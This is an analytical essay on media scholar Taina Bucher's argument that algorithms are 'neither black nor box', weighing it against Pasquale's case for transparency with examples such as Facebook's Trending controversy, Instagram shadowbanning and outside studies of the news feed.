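# Taina Bucher on knowing algorithms: "neither black nor box" and the limits of transparency

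## What a black box is, and why algorithms came to be called one

A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs an observer can record but whose inner workings are hidden. The phrase comes from wartime engineering. Journalists, lawyers and social scientists now apply it to algorithms, the coded instructions that turn an input into an output, and especially to those that companies like Google and Facebook use to decide what people see. The media scholar Taina Bucher, who also uses "algorithm" for the wider system of code, data and people around the instructions, thinks "black box" is a poor description. In her view, the wish to open the box distracts from much that outsiders can learn without opening it.

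Bucher earned a doctorate in media studies at Oslo in 2012, taught in Copenhagen from 2013 to 2019, and has since returned to the University of Oslo as a professor.

### Bucher's texts, 2012 to 2018

Bucher's work on algorithms began with Facebook. *Want to Be on the Top?*, a 2012 journal article that grew out of her 2011 study of the news feed, is about how posts are ranked and how that ranking threatens users with invisibility. Not everyone read it as an attack on the black box metaphor. In *Unknowing Algorithms*, Paßmann and Boersma cite it when discussing algorithmic black boxes that nobody can open, even in theory.

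Bucher made this attack in 2016 in *Neither Black Nor Box: Ways of Knowing Algorithms*, a chapter for a handbook of research methods. That year Bucher also published *The Algorithmic Imaginary*, an article based on Facebook users' accounts of how they think algorithms work and how they should work. Both lines of work feed into *If…Then*, in which Bucher (2018) draws on field observations and 55 interviews to argue that algorithms exist in many ways beyond their code. The book covers the news feed, ordinary users and the people who produce the news. Chapter 3 is a reworked version of the 2016 chapter, with a new subtitle, *(Un)knowing Algorithms*.

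In 2016 Bucher granted that the black box usefully points to some difficulties in knowing algorithms, but called it a distraction from more pressing questions. As a remedy, she proposed applying well-known research methods in new areas. The later version, *Neither Black nor Box* (Bucher, 2018), begins instead with what algorithms are. It describes them as multiple, variable and "eventful", meaning that they are changing processes which exist in particular situations, and ends by treating the black box as a political claim as well as a claim about knowledge.

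The sources also differ. The 2016 references include Marx on commodities, Freud on fetishism and two essays by William Pietz on the history of the fetish, an object to which people ascribe powers of its own. The 2018 text relies on two writers who are absent from those references. It takes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead the idea that a thing is what it becomes, and from the sociologist Linsey McGoey the idea of "strategic unknowns", ignorance that people maintain because it is useful to them.

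### The sealed box

Bucher takes the history of the term "black box" from a 2011 study by von Hilgers. That history begins with a black tin trunk that a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard carried to the United States in the autumn of 1940. The trunk contained the cavity magnetron, an electronic device on which the Allies went on to build their radar, as Brittain (1985) recounts in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*. The British had hesitated to share the design because they feared German intelligence would obtain it. In Bucher's telling, the trunk went to the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the magnetron was a second black box inside the first. According to Brittain, though, the disclosure of the magnetron led to the laboratory's founding later that year. Its staff developed a variety of magnetrons and put them into more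 than 100 radar systems.

The first black box in this history was carried across an ocean so that an ally could open it. Its contents were kept secret from the enemy, but sharing them with a small circle of trusted people made them valuable. Present-day proposals for auditing algorithms use a civilian version of this arrangement.

Captured enemy equipment might contain a self-destruct mechanism, Bucher notes, so anyone who wanted to understand it had reason to leave it shut. The historian Peter Galison called the habits of thought that developed around such objects "radar philosophy", and Bucher follows him in seeing those habits as leading to cybernetics, the science of control and feedback in machines and living things.

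The classic treatment is in the cybernetician Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which has a chapter on "the Problem of the Black Box". An engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to deduce what they can about its contents. Ashby mentions a literal case, in which a secret bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without breaking the seal, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. But a doctor testing a patient with brain damage faces the same problem, and so does a child working out what a door handle does to the latch.

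Ashby's procedure is to fix a set of inputs and a set of outputs, vary the inputs, and write down what happens at each step. With nothing known about the box, throwing dice to choose the inputs is as defensible as any other method. Ashby calls the resulting record a protocol. In the worked example the box has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. The experimenter records 17 states in a row, which gives 16 transitions, and then sorts them by asking what followed each output under each input:

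| Input | after f | after g | after h | after j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not observed | h | f |

All three times the box was at h with the input at α, it moved next to j. Every other cell with an entry is just as consistent, so the experimenter can treat the box as a determinate machine and predict its behavior. If the input stays at α, the box settles at f within two steps. If the input stays at β, the box settles at h from any starting output except g.

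If the entries had conflicted, the experimenter could have looked for a missing variable, just as a chemist might find that traces of chloride were upsetting the results. The other option would have been to stop trying to predict single steps and look for regularity in averages.

The empty cell cannot be filled, because nothing in the table leads back to g and the experimenter can never return there to test β. Ashby calls such states inaccessible. His examples are an enemy mine that explodes under investigation and an animal that learns, since no simple manipulation can restore its untrained state. A news feed that adjusts to each click seems to resemble the learning animal.

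Ashby holds that an experimenter can learn from a given record of inputs and outputs only what re-coding that record yields. A box's behaviour is not enough to determine its wiring. Ashby gives the example of a heavy wheel that turns on a spring against the drag of a liquid, and an electrical circuit with matching values. If the middle of each is covered, no series of tests, however long, can tell them apart.

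Ashby's black box is a way of finding things out, with a stated limit, whereas in everyday speech a black box stands for whatever people cannot know. Bucher concedes in 2018 that some things are "fundamentally not discoverable", a phrase that comes from Ashby by way of von Hilgers. Ashby uses the words in a question about which properties of a box an experimenter can discover. The chapter answers that the experimenter can discover the box's behaviour, but its internal connections only up to a point.

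### Latour's projector

Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science, turned "black box" into a verb. In his *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999), blackboxing is the process by which a network of people and parts comes to look like one stable thing. His example is an overhead projector. While a lecture runs smoothly, nobody thinks about the projector, and for practical purposes it has no parts. When it breaks down, repairers gather to adjust a lens and tighten a bulb, and the audience remembers that the machine has many components, each with its own function and each itself a black box. The people matter as much as the components, because the lecture hall now contains a group working around an object. After the repair, the group disperses and the projector goes unnoticed again.

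Ashby takes the closed box as given and asks what one can infer about its inside, while Latour asks how it came to be closed. In Latour's account, a thing becomes a black box by working well, and people can reverse the process. Opening the box never reaches a final layer, because each part inside is another box with other people behind it. Someone who "opens" a ranking algorithm in this sense would expect to find engineers, guidelines, data suppliers and users, as well as code. Bucher's argument owes far more to Latour's version than to Ashby's.

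### The case for opening it

Most critics of algorithms have thought of the black box more simply, as something valuable that a company keeps secret. The press helped spread this idea by promising readers the "secret sauce" of Google, Facebook or Netflix, as in four headlines from 2007 to 2014 that appear in the references of Bucher's 2016 chapter.

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale based an argument on the metaphor, using "black box" to mean both a sealed system and a recording device. He argues that companies in search, finance and reputation scoring record people's lives in minute detail, while those people know almost nothing about how the companies use the records. Pasquale compares this to a one-way mirror. The imbalance harms people whose scores are wrong and weakens competition between firms. It also makes wrongdoing hard to establish, because outsiders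 who don't know how Google ranks sites can't tell when the company is serving its users in good faith and when it is favouring its own business.

Ashby's result about wiring makes that last point stronger than Pasquale's critics tend to allow. If quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a system's behaviour may not reveal whether the people running it are acting in good faith. One of Pasquale's own cases illustrates this. In late September 2011, many tweets about the Occupy Wall Street protests carried the tags #OWS and #occupy, but neither tag appeared on Twitter's list of trending topics, and supporters accused the company of censorship. Twitter replied that the list reflects how fast a term is spreading, not how popular it is. Censorship and Twitter's formula would each explain the missing tags. With a long record of tweets and trending lists, an outsider could check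 whether the formula holds in general, but could hardly rule out a quiet intervention in one instance.

Outside observation catches some harms. By running searches, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that names common among African Americans brought up advertisements suggestive of arrest records more often than other searches did. But anyone who wants to stop this pattern needs to know its cause, which the searches don't reveal. Writing about credit scores in 2014, Pasquale and Danielle Citron therefore asked for both the source code and the programmers' notes as material for a test of human bias.

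Pasquale treats disclosure as a matter of degree, in depth, reach and timing. He proposes inspection "if not by the public at large, at least by some trusted auditor", rather than requiring companies to publish everything. Kroll and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that secrecy keeps people from gaming a system and keeps companies within the laws on disclosing data. These are the usual defences of secrecy, but neither is a reason to withhold the system from an inspector who is bound to confidentiality.

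### Three kinds of opacity

A harder question for Pasquale came from a reviewer, the law professor Alan Rubel, who asked what work the metaphor was doing, and whether the black boxes of search, finance and reputation had anything in common except obscurity. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) suggests that even the obscurity is of several kinds. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) summarises the paper, Burrell separates three that earlier debate had often run together:

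- Intentional opacity: a company or agency deliberately conceals how its system works.
- Illiterate opacity: the workings make sense only to people with technical training, so that most of those affected could not follow them even with the code in hand.
- Intrinsic opacity: the complexity of machine learning itself defeats understanding. Engineers supply data and a procedure for learning from it, and the rules that result may combine so many factors that the engineers cannot follow them either.

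The sociologist Angèle Christin later extended the list in *The Ethnographer and the Algorithm*, where she counts the size of such systems as a separate source of opacity.

Pasquale's remedy works better against some of these than others. Disclosure directly addresses concealment, and a trusted auditor can supply the skill that other people lack. A right of inspection helps much less with the complexity of machine learning, because the auditor may receive every line of code and every number in the model and still be unable to say why it turned down a particular loan. The auditor may well then resort to Ashby's procedure of varying the inputs, despite having full access to the model.

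## The argument that algorithms are neither black nor boxes

An auditor who holds every line of code and still has to vary the inputs has opened the box without finding the answer inside. Cases like this give some support to Bucher's view that the box was the wrong thing to worry about. The 2018 chapter doesn't number the steps of its argument, but it has four premises:

1. An algorithm that a company hides is not therefore unknowable, and seeing more of it does not always mean understanding more.
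2. A platform runs many algorithms and keeps changing them, so the box holds no single thing.
3. The useful question is when an algorithm acts and on whose behalf, not where in the system the power to act sits.
4. Calling an algorithm a black box can serve the company that owns it.

### Hidden but not unknowable

Bucher accepts that trade secrets make algorithms hard to know, but the argument's first premise is that people have come to treat "hard to know" as "unknowable" without much argument. Outsiders can often learn something about how an algorithm works. In August 2016, Facebook changed the software behind Trending, its list of popular news topics, and two reporters at Quartz tried to work out how it operated. Lichterman (2016) wrote about their attempt within a week of the change, but warned that few people outside the company, if any, really knew.

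The second half of the premise comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, a critic of audits that make universities produce ever more records of their assessments, publications and funding. Strathern holds that there is "nothing innocent about making the invisible visible". Too much information can get in the way of understanding, and whoever chooses what to show also directs people's attention.

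Bucher therefore argues that the first step in knowing algorithms is to "unknow" them. This means questioning one's assumptions about algorithms until the familiar looks slightly strange, without discarding what one already knows. A computer scientist might start with the social life that produces the data, and a sociologist with how computers reach decisions. Bucher links unknowing to what the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina calls negative knowledge, which covers the limits of our knowing, the mistakes we make in trying to know, and the things we would rather not find out.

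Bucher gives an example from September 2016, when the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* and the prime minister, Erna Solberg, accused Facebook of censoring "Terror of War", a Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph of a naked girl. They thought an algorithm should be able to tell a famous picture from ordinary nudity. Bucher asks why they thought so, given that people expect Facebook to take down images of naked girls. Reading the code would not have answered her question, which was about what the critics wanted from the system.

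People affected by a decision usually want something more specific. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people subject to power have a right to explanation, and the Blog of the APA's *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025) applies her argument to social media. People need to know the rules to comply with them and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. A general idea of how ranking systems behave helps only a little with either. Someone whose posts have stopped reaching people needs to know which rule the company applied to those posts.

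Bucher can grant all this. She says that calls for transparency have merit, and denies only that knowing an algorithm requires opening it. Vredenburgh's right is also a right to rules and reasons, which a company could give without publishing any code. But the concession leaves Bucher with a fairly modest premise. It counts against the view that outsiders can learn nothing without the source code, and does little to weaken the demand of someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan.

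### No single version to reveal

Bucher bases the second premise on an account of Netflix by two of its product owners, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt. They list at least eight algorithms behind the recommendations. One ranks the whole catalogue for each member, another chooses the titles in the Top Picks row, and another assembles the page of rows. The reporter Will Oremus described Facebook's news feed as a collection of hundreds of smaller algorithms, each solving a small part of the problem of what to show people.

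These parts also keep changing, largely through A/B tests, in which a company gives some users a different version of the product without telling them and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. If the new version does better, it replaces the old one. Netflix often tests 5 to 10 versions at once, typically for 2 to 6 months, and runs several tests in parallel. If it ran ten tests of five versions each at once, and assigned members to each test independently, there would be 5¹⁰ possible combinations, or nearly 9.8 million. Anyone who asks to see "the" Netflix algorithm therefore has to specify which version, for which test group, and when.

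This is why Bucher calls algorithms eventful. The idea comes from Whitehead, who held that there is "no going behind" the things that actually occur to find something more real. The recommendations a member sees on a given evening come from that member's viewing history, other people's viewing, the titles on offer and the versions being tested. On Bucher's account, there is no master algorithm behind these recommendations that they merely copy.

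The Netflix figures don't support quite so strong a claim. Each version under test is a definite piece of software, and an A/B test only works if the company records who received which version. Netflix must therefore be able to find out what it showed to whom, at least while a test runs, so its records cover much of the variation that outsiders can't trace.

Having many changing parts may also make a system harder for outsiders to understand. If size alone makes a system opaque, as Christin holds, one with hundreds of moving parts is more opaque than one with a single part. Bucher partly concedes this by admitting that constant experiments complicate any effort to know algorithms. Bucher could reply that this difficulty is different from secrecy, since publishing the code on one particular day would not remove it. That seems right, and it means that a useful disclosure has to specify the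 version, the user and the date. But Pasquale, who treats timing as one of the ways in which disclosure can vary, could accept this. The second premise is therefore an objection to relying on a single disclosure, but not to repeated inspection.

The word "eventful" raises a separate problem. In a review of the book, *Taina Bucher, If . . . Then*, Cao (2019) asks how Bucher's use of the concept differs from earlier ones, such as that of the historian William Sewell in 2005. Sewell reserves the word "event" for rare happenings that transform social structures. Cao had earlier described Occupy Wall Street as a "noneventful" movement, which makes sense only if some things are not events. In Bucher's usage, every algorithm is eventful all the time, so the word can't distinguish the moments when an algorithm makes a difference. Bucher needs that distinction because the next step of the argument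 is that algorithms matter only sometimes. Bucher could answer that the concept comes from Whitehead and owes nothing to Sewell, but the chapter doesn't draw the contrast. Cao is more positive about the book's methods and their use in the case studies, and considers them its most valuable contribution.

### Trending Topics, 2016

Bucher uses "agency" to mean, roughly, the capacity to make a difference to what happens. Following Latour and the philosopher Karen Barad, Bucher treats agency as something that people and things have together, in particular arrangements, and so considers it a mistake to look for its true location. The chapter's main example is the dispute over Facebook's Trending section.

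Facebook launched Trending in 2014. Software proposed the topics, and a team of journalism graduates approved them and wrote short headlines. On May 9, 2016, the website Gizmodo reported claims by several unnamed former workers that the team routinely kept out conservative stories and inserted others that were not trending. John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg the next day. DW's *Facebook denies anti-conservative bias* (2016) reported that his letter disputed the idea that Trending was produced by a "neutral, objective algorithm". According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Facebook on Political Manipulation Allegations*, he asked who was "ultimately responsible" for approving the content, what Facebook would do to hold individuals accountable, and whether it kept a record of the stories that its curators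 had put in or taken out.

In Bucher's view, the dispute assumed that bias must lie in either the software or the staff, but Facebook's leaked guidelines show that other people also shaped the results. Editors were to label a topic a "National Story" or "Major Story" according to how many of ten news outlets, listed as particularly central, had it on the front page. A major trend on Facebook therefore depended partly on what editors at established news organisations had thought important that day, and partly on users, whose clicks supplied the data.

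Facebook's own two-week investigation found something similar. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*, the company reported no evidence of systematic political bias, though it could not exclude isolated actions by a reviewer with an improper motive. It admitted that its guidance before July 2015 may have shut out some popular topics, because it "prevented or delayed acceptance" of topics that major news organisations had not covered. This is perhaps the best evidence for Bucher's third premise, because a topic could fail to trend even though the software had found it and the editor had nothing against it.

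In late August, Facebook's *Search FYI* announced "a more algorithmically driven process" for the Trending feature. One reason it gave was scale, because people writing summaries by hand could not cover enough topics or countries. Newspapers linked the change to the spring's accusations, and The Star's *Facebook changes 'trending' feature to rely less on human editors* (2016) presented it as a further step towards eliminating human bias. Bucher writes that Facebook fired 26 editors. The number was uncertain at the time, and Ponsford, in *Facebook’s ‘trending’ news feature now edited by computers rather than humans*, put it at up to 18. Entrepreneur's *Facebook Trending Topics Loses Human Editors* pointed out that the editors were contractors hired through the consulting firm Accenture, not Facebook employees.

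People still had a role in the process. Fortune (2016) reported that engineers would take over the quality checks and that staff would still stop "lunch" from trending every day around noon. Within two days of the editors' departure, Trending was sending readers to a fake story about the Fox News presenter Megyn Kelly, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2016). By the following May, Facebook had changed the section again. Its *Update on Trending* (2017) explained that the choice of stories within a topic depended on factors such as engagement and links from other articles, and that Facebook did not use a predetermined list of eligible publications.

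Bucher is interested in how "the algorithm" came to stand for neutrality in this affair and "the human" for bias. In music, the values were reversed. Apple advertised the human curators of its streaming service, and Spotify employed 32 experts to put together playlists because it thought computers can't truly appreciate music. Newspapers have always had editors choose stories, and nobody demands that they stop. Bucher concludes that whether algorithms are called neutral and people biased depends on the setting and on who gains from these labels, not on the nature of either.

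A simpler explanation for part of the double standard is that Facebook had given a misleading account of its product, whereas readers know that a newspaper has editors. Thune said that private companies were "fully entitled to espouse their own views", and his stated worry was that Facebook's public descriptions of an objective algorithm could mislead users. One can share that worry without having a theory about where agency lies.

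His question about who was ultimately responsible is harder for Bucher to answer. If the outcome came from graduates, guidelines, ten news outlets, engineers, executives, software and millions of users, readers could easily conclude that nobody in particular has to answer for it. Bucher argues in the chapter that tracing the action to one source would be misleading, but she doesn't explain what a senator should do instead. Declan McDowell-Naylor, who reviewed Bucher's book in 2019 and liked its treatment of the black box, made a related complaint that the book has comparatively little about what algorithmic power means for democracies.

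Bucher could reply by separating cause from responsibility. One party can be responsible for an outcome that many contributed to, as when a court holds a firm liable for what its staff and machines did together. Asking on whose behalf the system acted leads fairly directly to Facebook, which wrote the guidelines, arranged for the contractors and told the public that the result was objective. Dismissing the contractors then looks like a poor remedy, since they had the least say over the rules. This is a good reply, but it also needs a principle that gives the party on whose behalf a system acts a duty to answer for it, and Bucher doesn't supply one.

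The case is also evidence against the claim that opening the box is a distraction. Bucher's analysis depends on leaked documents, and Thune got further details by demanding them. He said afterwards that Facebook's description of its method was far more detailed than before, and that the system had relied on human judgment more than the company had acknowledged. The disclosures covered guidelines and staffing arrangements rather than code, as Latour would lead one to expect, but they came out because people insisted on seeing inside.

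### Ignorance as an alibi

The fourth premise rests on McGoey's "strategic unknowns", or useful ignorance. After a disaster, for example, officials can reduce the blame they receive by insisting that nobody could have seen it coming. In one version, which McGoey calls a knowledge alibi, people defend their own ignorance by pointing to the ignorance of experts above them. A better expert makes a stronger alibi, because if the expert didn't know, presumably nobody could.

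Bucher finds the same appeal to the unknown in talk about algorithms. A card company blocks a purchase as suspicious but can't say why. According to a headline in *The Atlantic*, even the people who write algorithms don't really know how they work. Bucher replies that engineers know the general principles of these systems well, which is why they use them, whether or not they can explain individual machine-learning decisions. Teams build the systems in layers, so no one person can understand the whole, just as no one person can understand everything about how the University of Copenhagen works. One might add that people would still expect the university to explain its decisions.

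The chapter gives few cases in which a company demonstrably gains from such an alibi. Kelley Cotter's *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (2021) provides something close to one. Cotter interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and collected posts, blogs and videos about "shadowbanning", the suspected practice of making an account's posts nearly invisible to people who don't already follow it, without telling the owner. About half of the influencers believed in it. Their evidence was often specific, such as a post that carried the usual hashtags but drew no views from them.

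Instagram's explanations varied. In 2017 it blamed a glitch and said it lacked the resources to fix it. In 2018 it said shadowbanning was not real. Its head, Adam Mosseri, later repeated the denial and added that nobody was guaranteed a place in Explore, the page where the app suggests posts from strangers. Yet Instagram did hide recent posts under certain restricted hashtags and filter out material that broke its policies. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, names YouTube and Facebook, Instagram's parent company, as the platforms that have most clearly acknowledged reducing the visibility of posts. They call these measures "borderline content" policies, so much of the dispute was over the word "shadowbanning".

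Instagram's denial still convinced one influencer that the bans didn't exist, even though colleagues at a marketing firm had been trying to work out what triggered them. Others kept believing in the bans and trusted the company less. Cotter describes this as "black box gaslighting", when a platform uses its reputation as the authority on its own algorithms to make users doubt what they know. Cotter doesn't claim to know whether Instagram intended it.

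This is good evidence that opacity can serve an algorithm's owner, but the mechanism is almost the reverse of McGoey's. Someone with a knowledge alibi says that nobody can know, whereas Instagram claimed to know and said the influencers were wrong. The case is also a problem for Bucher's first premise. The influencers had learned a fair amount from outside, by comparing notes and checking from second accounts whether their posts appeared, but this did them little good as long as the company could contradict them. The platforms have the advantage in what Cotter calls an "epistemic contest". *Platform gaslighting*, a later study of 36 sets of interviews and six public statements, describes similar contradictions at TikTok and at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

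In 2023 Instagram began to disclose more, using its Account Status page to show users whether their posts were ineligible for recommendation. Carolina Are (2026), in *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency*, surveyed 100 people who post pole dancing, a group that Instagram had apologised to in 2019 for wrongly demoting their hashtags. Respondents reported that the page showed them a violation had been detected but did little to explain how to avoid another or to help them get the decision reversed. Are, who belongs to this community, chose it because shadowbanning affects it heavily, so the survey can't show how the page works for most users. The survey supports Strathern's warning that people can see more without understanding more, though these users wanted a fuller explanation as the remedy.

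Bucher and Pasquale agree that secrecy serves power. Bucher adds that critics may help a company when they repeat that its systems are impenetrable. The anthropologist Nick Seaver makes a similar argument about audits that treat the inside of an algorithm as unknowable, which Carrigan (2019), in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, calls powerful. The shadowbanning dispute lends this little support. Instagram benefited from real secrecy about its ranking, and would have done so even if no critic had ever used the phrase "black box". When a company's engineers say that nobody can tell why their system did something, the claim may be a knowledge alibi or it may be true. An independent expert with access to the system is best placed to find out, and Pasquale was asking for that kind of access.

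## Three ways of studying an algorithm from outside

Bucher had no such access to Facebook, and neither do most researchers who study large platforms. The 2018 chapter therefore closes with three "methodological tactics" for working from outside, each of which Bucher tries out in a later chapter. Reverse engineering is for things researchers know they don't know, such as how a feed ranks posts. Phenomenology, which starts from people's experience, is for things users have learned without quite noticing. The study of configurations, meaning what people and institutions make of "the algorithm" in a given setting, is for cases where ignorance is useful to someone.

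### Reverse engineering the news feed

Reverse engineering means working out a product's design from the finished product. Bucher has the looser aim of finding the general principles on which a system runs. She calls this practice technography because it describes a technology at work much as an ethnographer describes a culture. The technographer reads patents, conference papers, engineers' talks and press reports, then experiments with inputs and outputs as Ashby did. Programming skills help but aren't essential. Experiments aren't essential either, since one of Bucher's models is Bernhard Rieder's account of the Bayes classifier, a standard technique for sorting items by probability. Rieder draws out the values and assumptions that come with the technique itself.

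In Facebook's case the reading alone went a long way. At a developers' conference in April 2010, the company's engineers described EdgeRank, the algorithm that then ranked the news feed. They called a post an object, and each like or comment on it an edge. A post's score was the sum, over all its edges, of three numbers multiplied together:

score = Σ (affinity × weight × time decay)

Affinity measures how much the viewer interacts with the person who made the edge. Weight depends on the type of edge, so a comment may count for more than a like. Time decay shrinks as the edge gets older. Here is how the formula would rank two posts, with invented numbers:

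| Post | Edges | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An acquaintance's photo, an hour old | Three likes from acquaintances | 3 × (0.2 × 1 × 0.9) | 0.54 |
| A sister's message, a day old | One comment from a brother | 0.9 × 3 × 0.4 | 1.08 |

The older message comes first, with twice the score, although fewer people reacted to it. But a user who sees only this order can't work out the numbers behind it, because the message would still come first if a comment had a weight of 2 (0.72) or if the viewer's affinity with the brother were only 0.5 (0.60). This is a small example of Ashby's point about wiring, and a good reason to look for general principles instead of the exact formula.

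Patent documents supplied more detail, describing systems in which emailing someone could count for more than viewing their profile, and weddings, births and new jobs could get priority. Someone planning a trip might see more from friends who had travelled recently, until the trip was over. Bucher warns that companies write patent applications for commercial purposes. One might add that these show what a company wanted to protect, and that Facebook may never have used the rule about trips. The formula also went out of date quickly. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, put the number of factors behind the feed at close to 100,000.

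Bucher then experimented on a single account, Bucher's own. In 2011 Facebook offered two versions of the feed, "top news", which Facebook selected, and "most recent", which most users took to be everything their friends had posted. Over several months, Bucher compared the two by finding the oldest story in top news and counting how many stories had appeared in the most recent feed since that story was posted. On one day in April, the most recent feed had 280 stories and top news had 45, or 16%. A story less than three hours old had a 40 to 50% chance of appearing in top news.

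However, 17 of the 45 were what Bucher calls communication stories, which Facebook made out of an exchange between two friends, such as one commenting on the other's photo. These didn't appear in the most recent feed. Allowing for them, Bucher lowers the estimate to 12%, the same figure that The Society Pages, a sociology site, gave when discussing the 2012 article. Removing all 17 would leave 28 of 280, or 10%.

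Two other counts concern how Facebook chose posts. In a sample of 42 top news posts, only three of the friends' stories had no likes or comments, which Bucher takes as a sign that the algorithm favoured posts that people had reacted to. In September, Bucher looked at top news, then at the most recent feed with its 300 or so new posts, then at top news again. Sixteen of the 47 posts had changed. The replacements were all between 12 and 23 hours old, and all were either communication stories or posts with a good number of reactions. Bucher thinks Facebook now registered the user as up to date and so gave less importance to freshness.

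These inferences are plausible but not secure. If nearly every post in the most recent feed also had a like, three out of 42 would be unremarkable, and posts in top news may have collected likes because Facebook put them there. The September comparison needed a control in which the user reloaded top news without opening the other feed, since the posts might have changed anyway. The baseline is also uncertain, because in February 2011 Facebook had quietly changed the default for "most recent" to show only the friends and pages a user interacted with most. Anyone who left that setting alone was comparing one filtered feed with another. One person's friends are also a poor guide to how the feed worked for everyone else.

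Still, Bucher's main finding held up. In 2014 Brian Boland, a Facebook marketing executive, wrote that of the 1,500 or more stories a person might see on logging in, the feed displayed about 300. That 20% is an average across users from three years later, so it need not match Bucher's figure exactly. But as an outsider with one account, she had found that Facebook withheld most of what friends posted, and had roughly estimated how much before the company did. This is probably the book's best support for the claim that hidden algorithms are not unknowable.

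Seaver's complaint about audits also applies to this kind of test. In a passage that Christin quotes, Seaver writes that such methods "participate in enacting an understanding of the algorithm as a black box". This is awkward for Bucher, who wants to discard that picture but takes the first tactic from Ashby's sealed box. Bucher concedes that media scholars have spent too much effort on technical details and too little on what engineers think and do, but points out that most companies keep researchers out. In the news feed chapter, Bucher relies on public sources to describe the six-week "boot camp" in which Facebook trained new engineers and the slogans about speed on its office walls. Seaver's objection seems fair against a researcher who concludes that inputs and outputs are all there is to know, but it is much weaker against one who counts posts because the company won't answer questions.

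Bucher (2012) also used the counts to support a political argument in *Want to be on the top?*. Michel Foucault had used the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, as a model of power that works by keeping people visible. Bucher reversed this idea, arguing that visibility on Facebook is scarce and users have to earn it by posting and reacting, so they are disciplined by the threat of disappearing. A count of posts can show that visibility was scarce, but finding out whether users felt threatened and behaved differently as a result requires asking them.

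### What users make of it

For *The algorithmic imaginary* (2016), Bucher searched Twitter for nine months from October 2014, using combinations such as "Facebook algorithm" and "algorithm AND creepy", and contacted 47 of the people whose tweets seemed personal. Twenty-five agreed to answer a few questions by email, 19 of them in the United States or Canada. Bucher asked what had led to the tweet, how they thought the algorithm worked, and whether knowing about it had changed how they used Facebook.

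Most of the Facebook users Bucher interviewed said they didn't know how the algorithm worked, but went on to explain how they thought it did. Michael, a 21-year-old musician, was convinced that a post sinks if it gets no reaction in about the first ten minutes, so he chose his wording and which evenings to post with that in mind. Lucas went out of his way to comment on friends' posts so that more people would see them. Jessa liked contradictory things to confuse the system. Kayla, who was single and had been looking online for a baby shower present, saw dating apps and pregnancy apps in the same set of suggestions and wondered how Facebook had categorized her.

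Bucher calls such ways of thinking the "algorithmic imaginary". The term covers what people think algorithms are, how they think algorithms work and should work, and what these ideas lead them to do. "Imaginary" here doesn't mean false. Bucher is especially interested in the feelings involved, and found that people tended to notice the algorithm when it did something that annoyed or unsettled them. The musician's ten minutes of anxiety are better evidence for the threat of invisibility than any count of posts.

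But Bucher recruited people who had already tweeted about the algorithm, so her interviews can't show how many users knew it existed. Eslami and colleagues had recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the US population in age, sex, race and income, and found that 25 (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook filtered the feed. These users thought that if they missed a friend's post, they must have scrolled past it or not logged in often enough. By contrast, 75% of the 464 users in a survey by Rader and Gray, which Bucher also cites, said that they didn't see everything their friends posted. The researchers asked different people different questions, and neither study gives a firm figure for users in general.

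The more damaging result for a method based on experience is that some of the unaware users had misjudged their friends. Eslami and colleagues built a program called FeedVis, which showed each participant everything their friends had posted next to what Facebook had let through. Some participants then realised they had wrongly assumed that a friend had stopped posting, or was keeping posts from them because the two weren't close. The mistake may have been less common than the abstract suggests, because the abstract says that participants "often" blamed friends in this way, while the results section attributes it only to some. But it was serious for those who made it, and they had made it by reflecting on their own experience.

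Users with more years on Facebook, more friends or a larger share of hidden posts were no more likely to know about the filter, but active users were. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group knew about it, and they pointed to the statistics Facebook gave them on how many people each post had reached. With only 40 participants, these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that people discover an algorithm through amateur reverse engineering, by adjusting settings and comparing results.

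Bucher instead concludes from research of this kind that beliefs about an algorithm affect what people do, whether or not the beliefs are true. In Bucher's words, "people also do things to algorithms". Facebook trains its ranking on what people do, so their beliefs help to shape the system.

The first half of this is well supported. When Eslami and colleagues wrote to their participants two to six months later, 21 of the 30 who replied had started trying to influence what they saw. Some visited friends' pages so that those friends would reappear in the feed, and others became choosier about what they liked. The second half is plausible, but neither study measured it. Someone's clicks can change their own feed fairly quickly. It is less clear whether some musicians' mistaken theory about the first ten minutes alters a model that Facebook trained on hundreds of millions of people.

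Even if it does, the answer doesn't help the participant who thought a friend had dropped her. She needed to know that her belief was false, and she learned that from two columns of posts, not from a closer study of how the feed made her feel. The phenomenological tactic teaches researchers about users, and about an algorithm only to the extent that users' ideas become part of it. Bucher may be content with that. When the Brazilian site DigiLabour asked whether research into how people make sense of algorithms is a form of audience study, she said yes.

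The philosopher Anthony Longo (2025) tries to give the approach a firmer basis in *How Do Social Media Algorithms Appear?*, which criticises studies of people's encounters with algorithms for invoking phenomenology without using its theory. This is slightly unfair to Bucher, who cites Maurice Merleau-Ponty in the article and Alfred Schütz in the book, though she makes little use of either. Longo draws on the "genetic" method of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which asks how an experience builds up over time out of earlier ones. On this account, an algorithm takes shape for users as they deal with a platform, rather than being a thing behind the screen. The process begins with a vague feeling that something is off and ends in an explicit theory of how the feed works.

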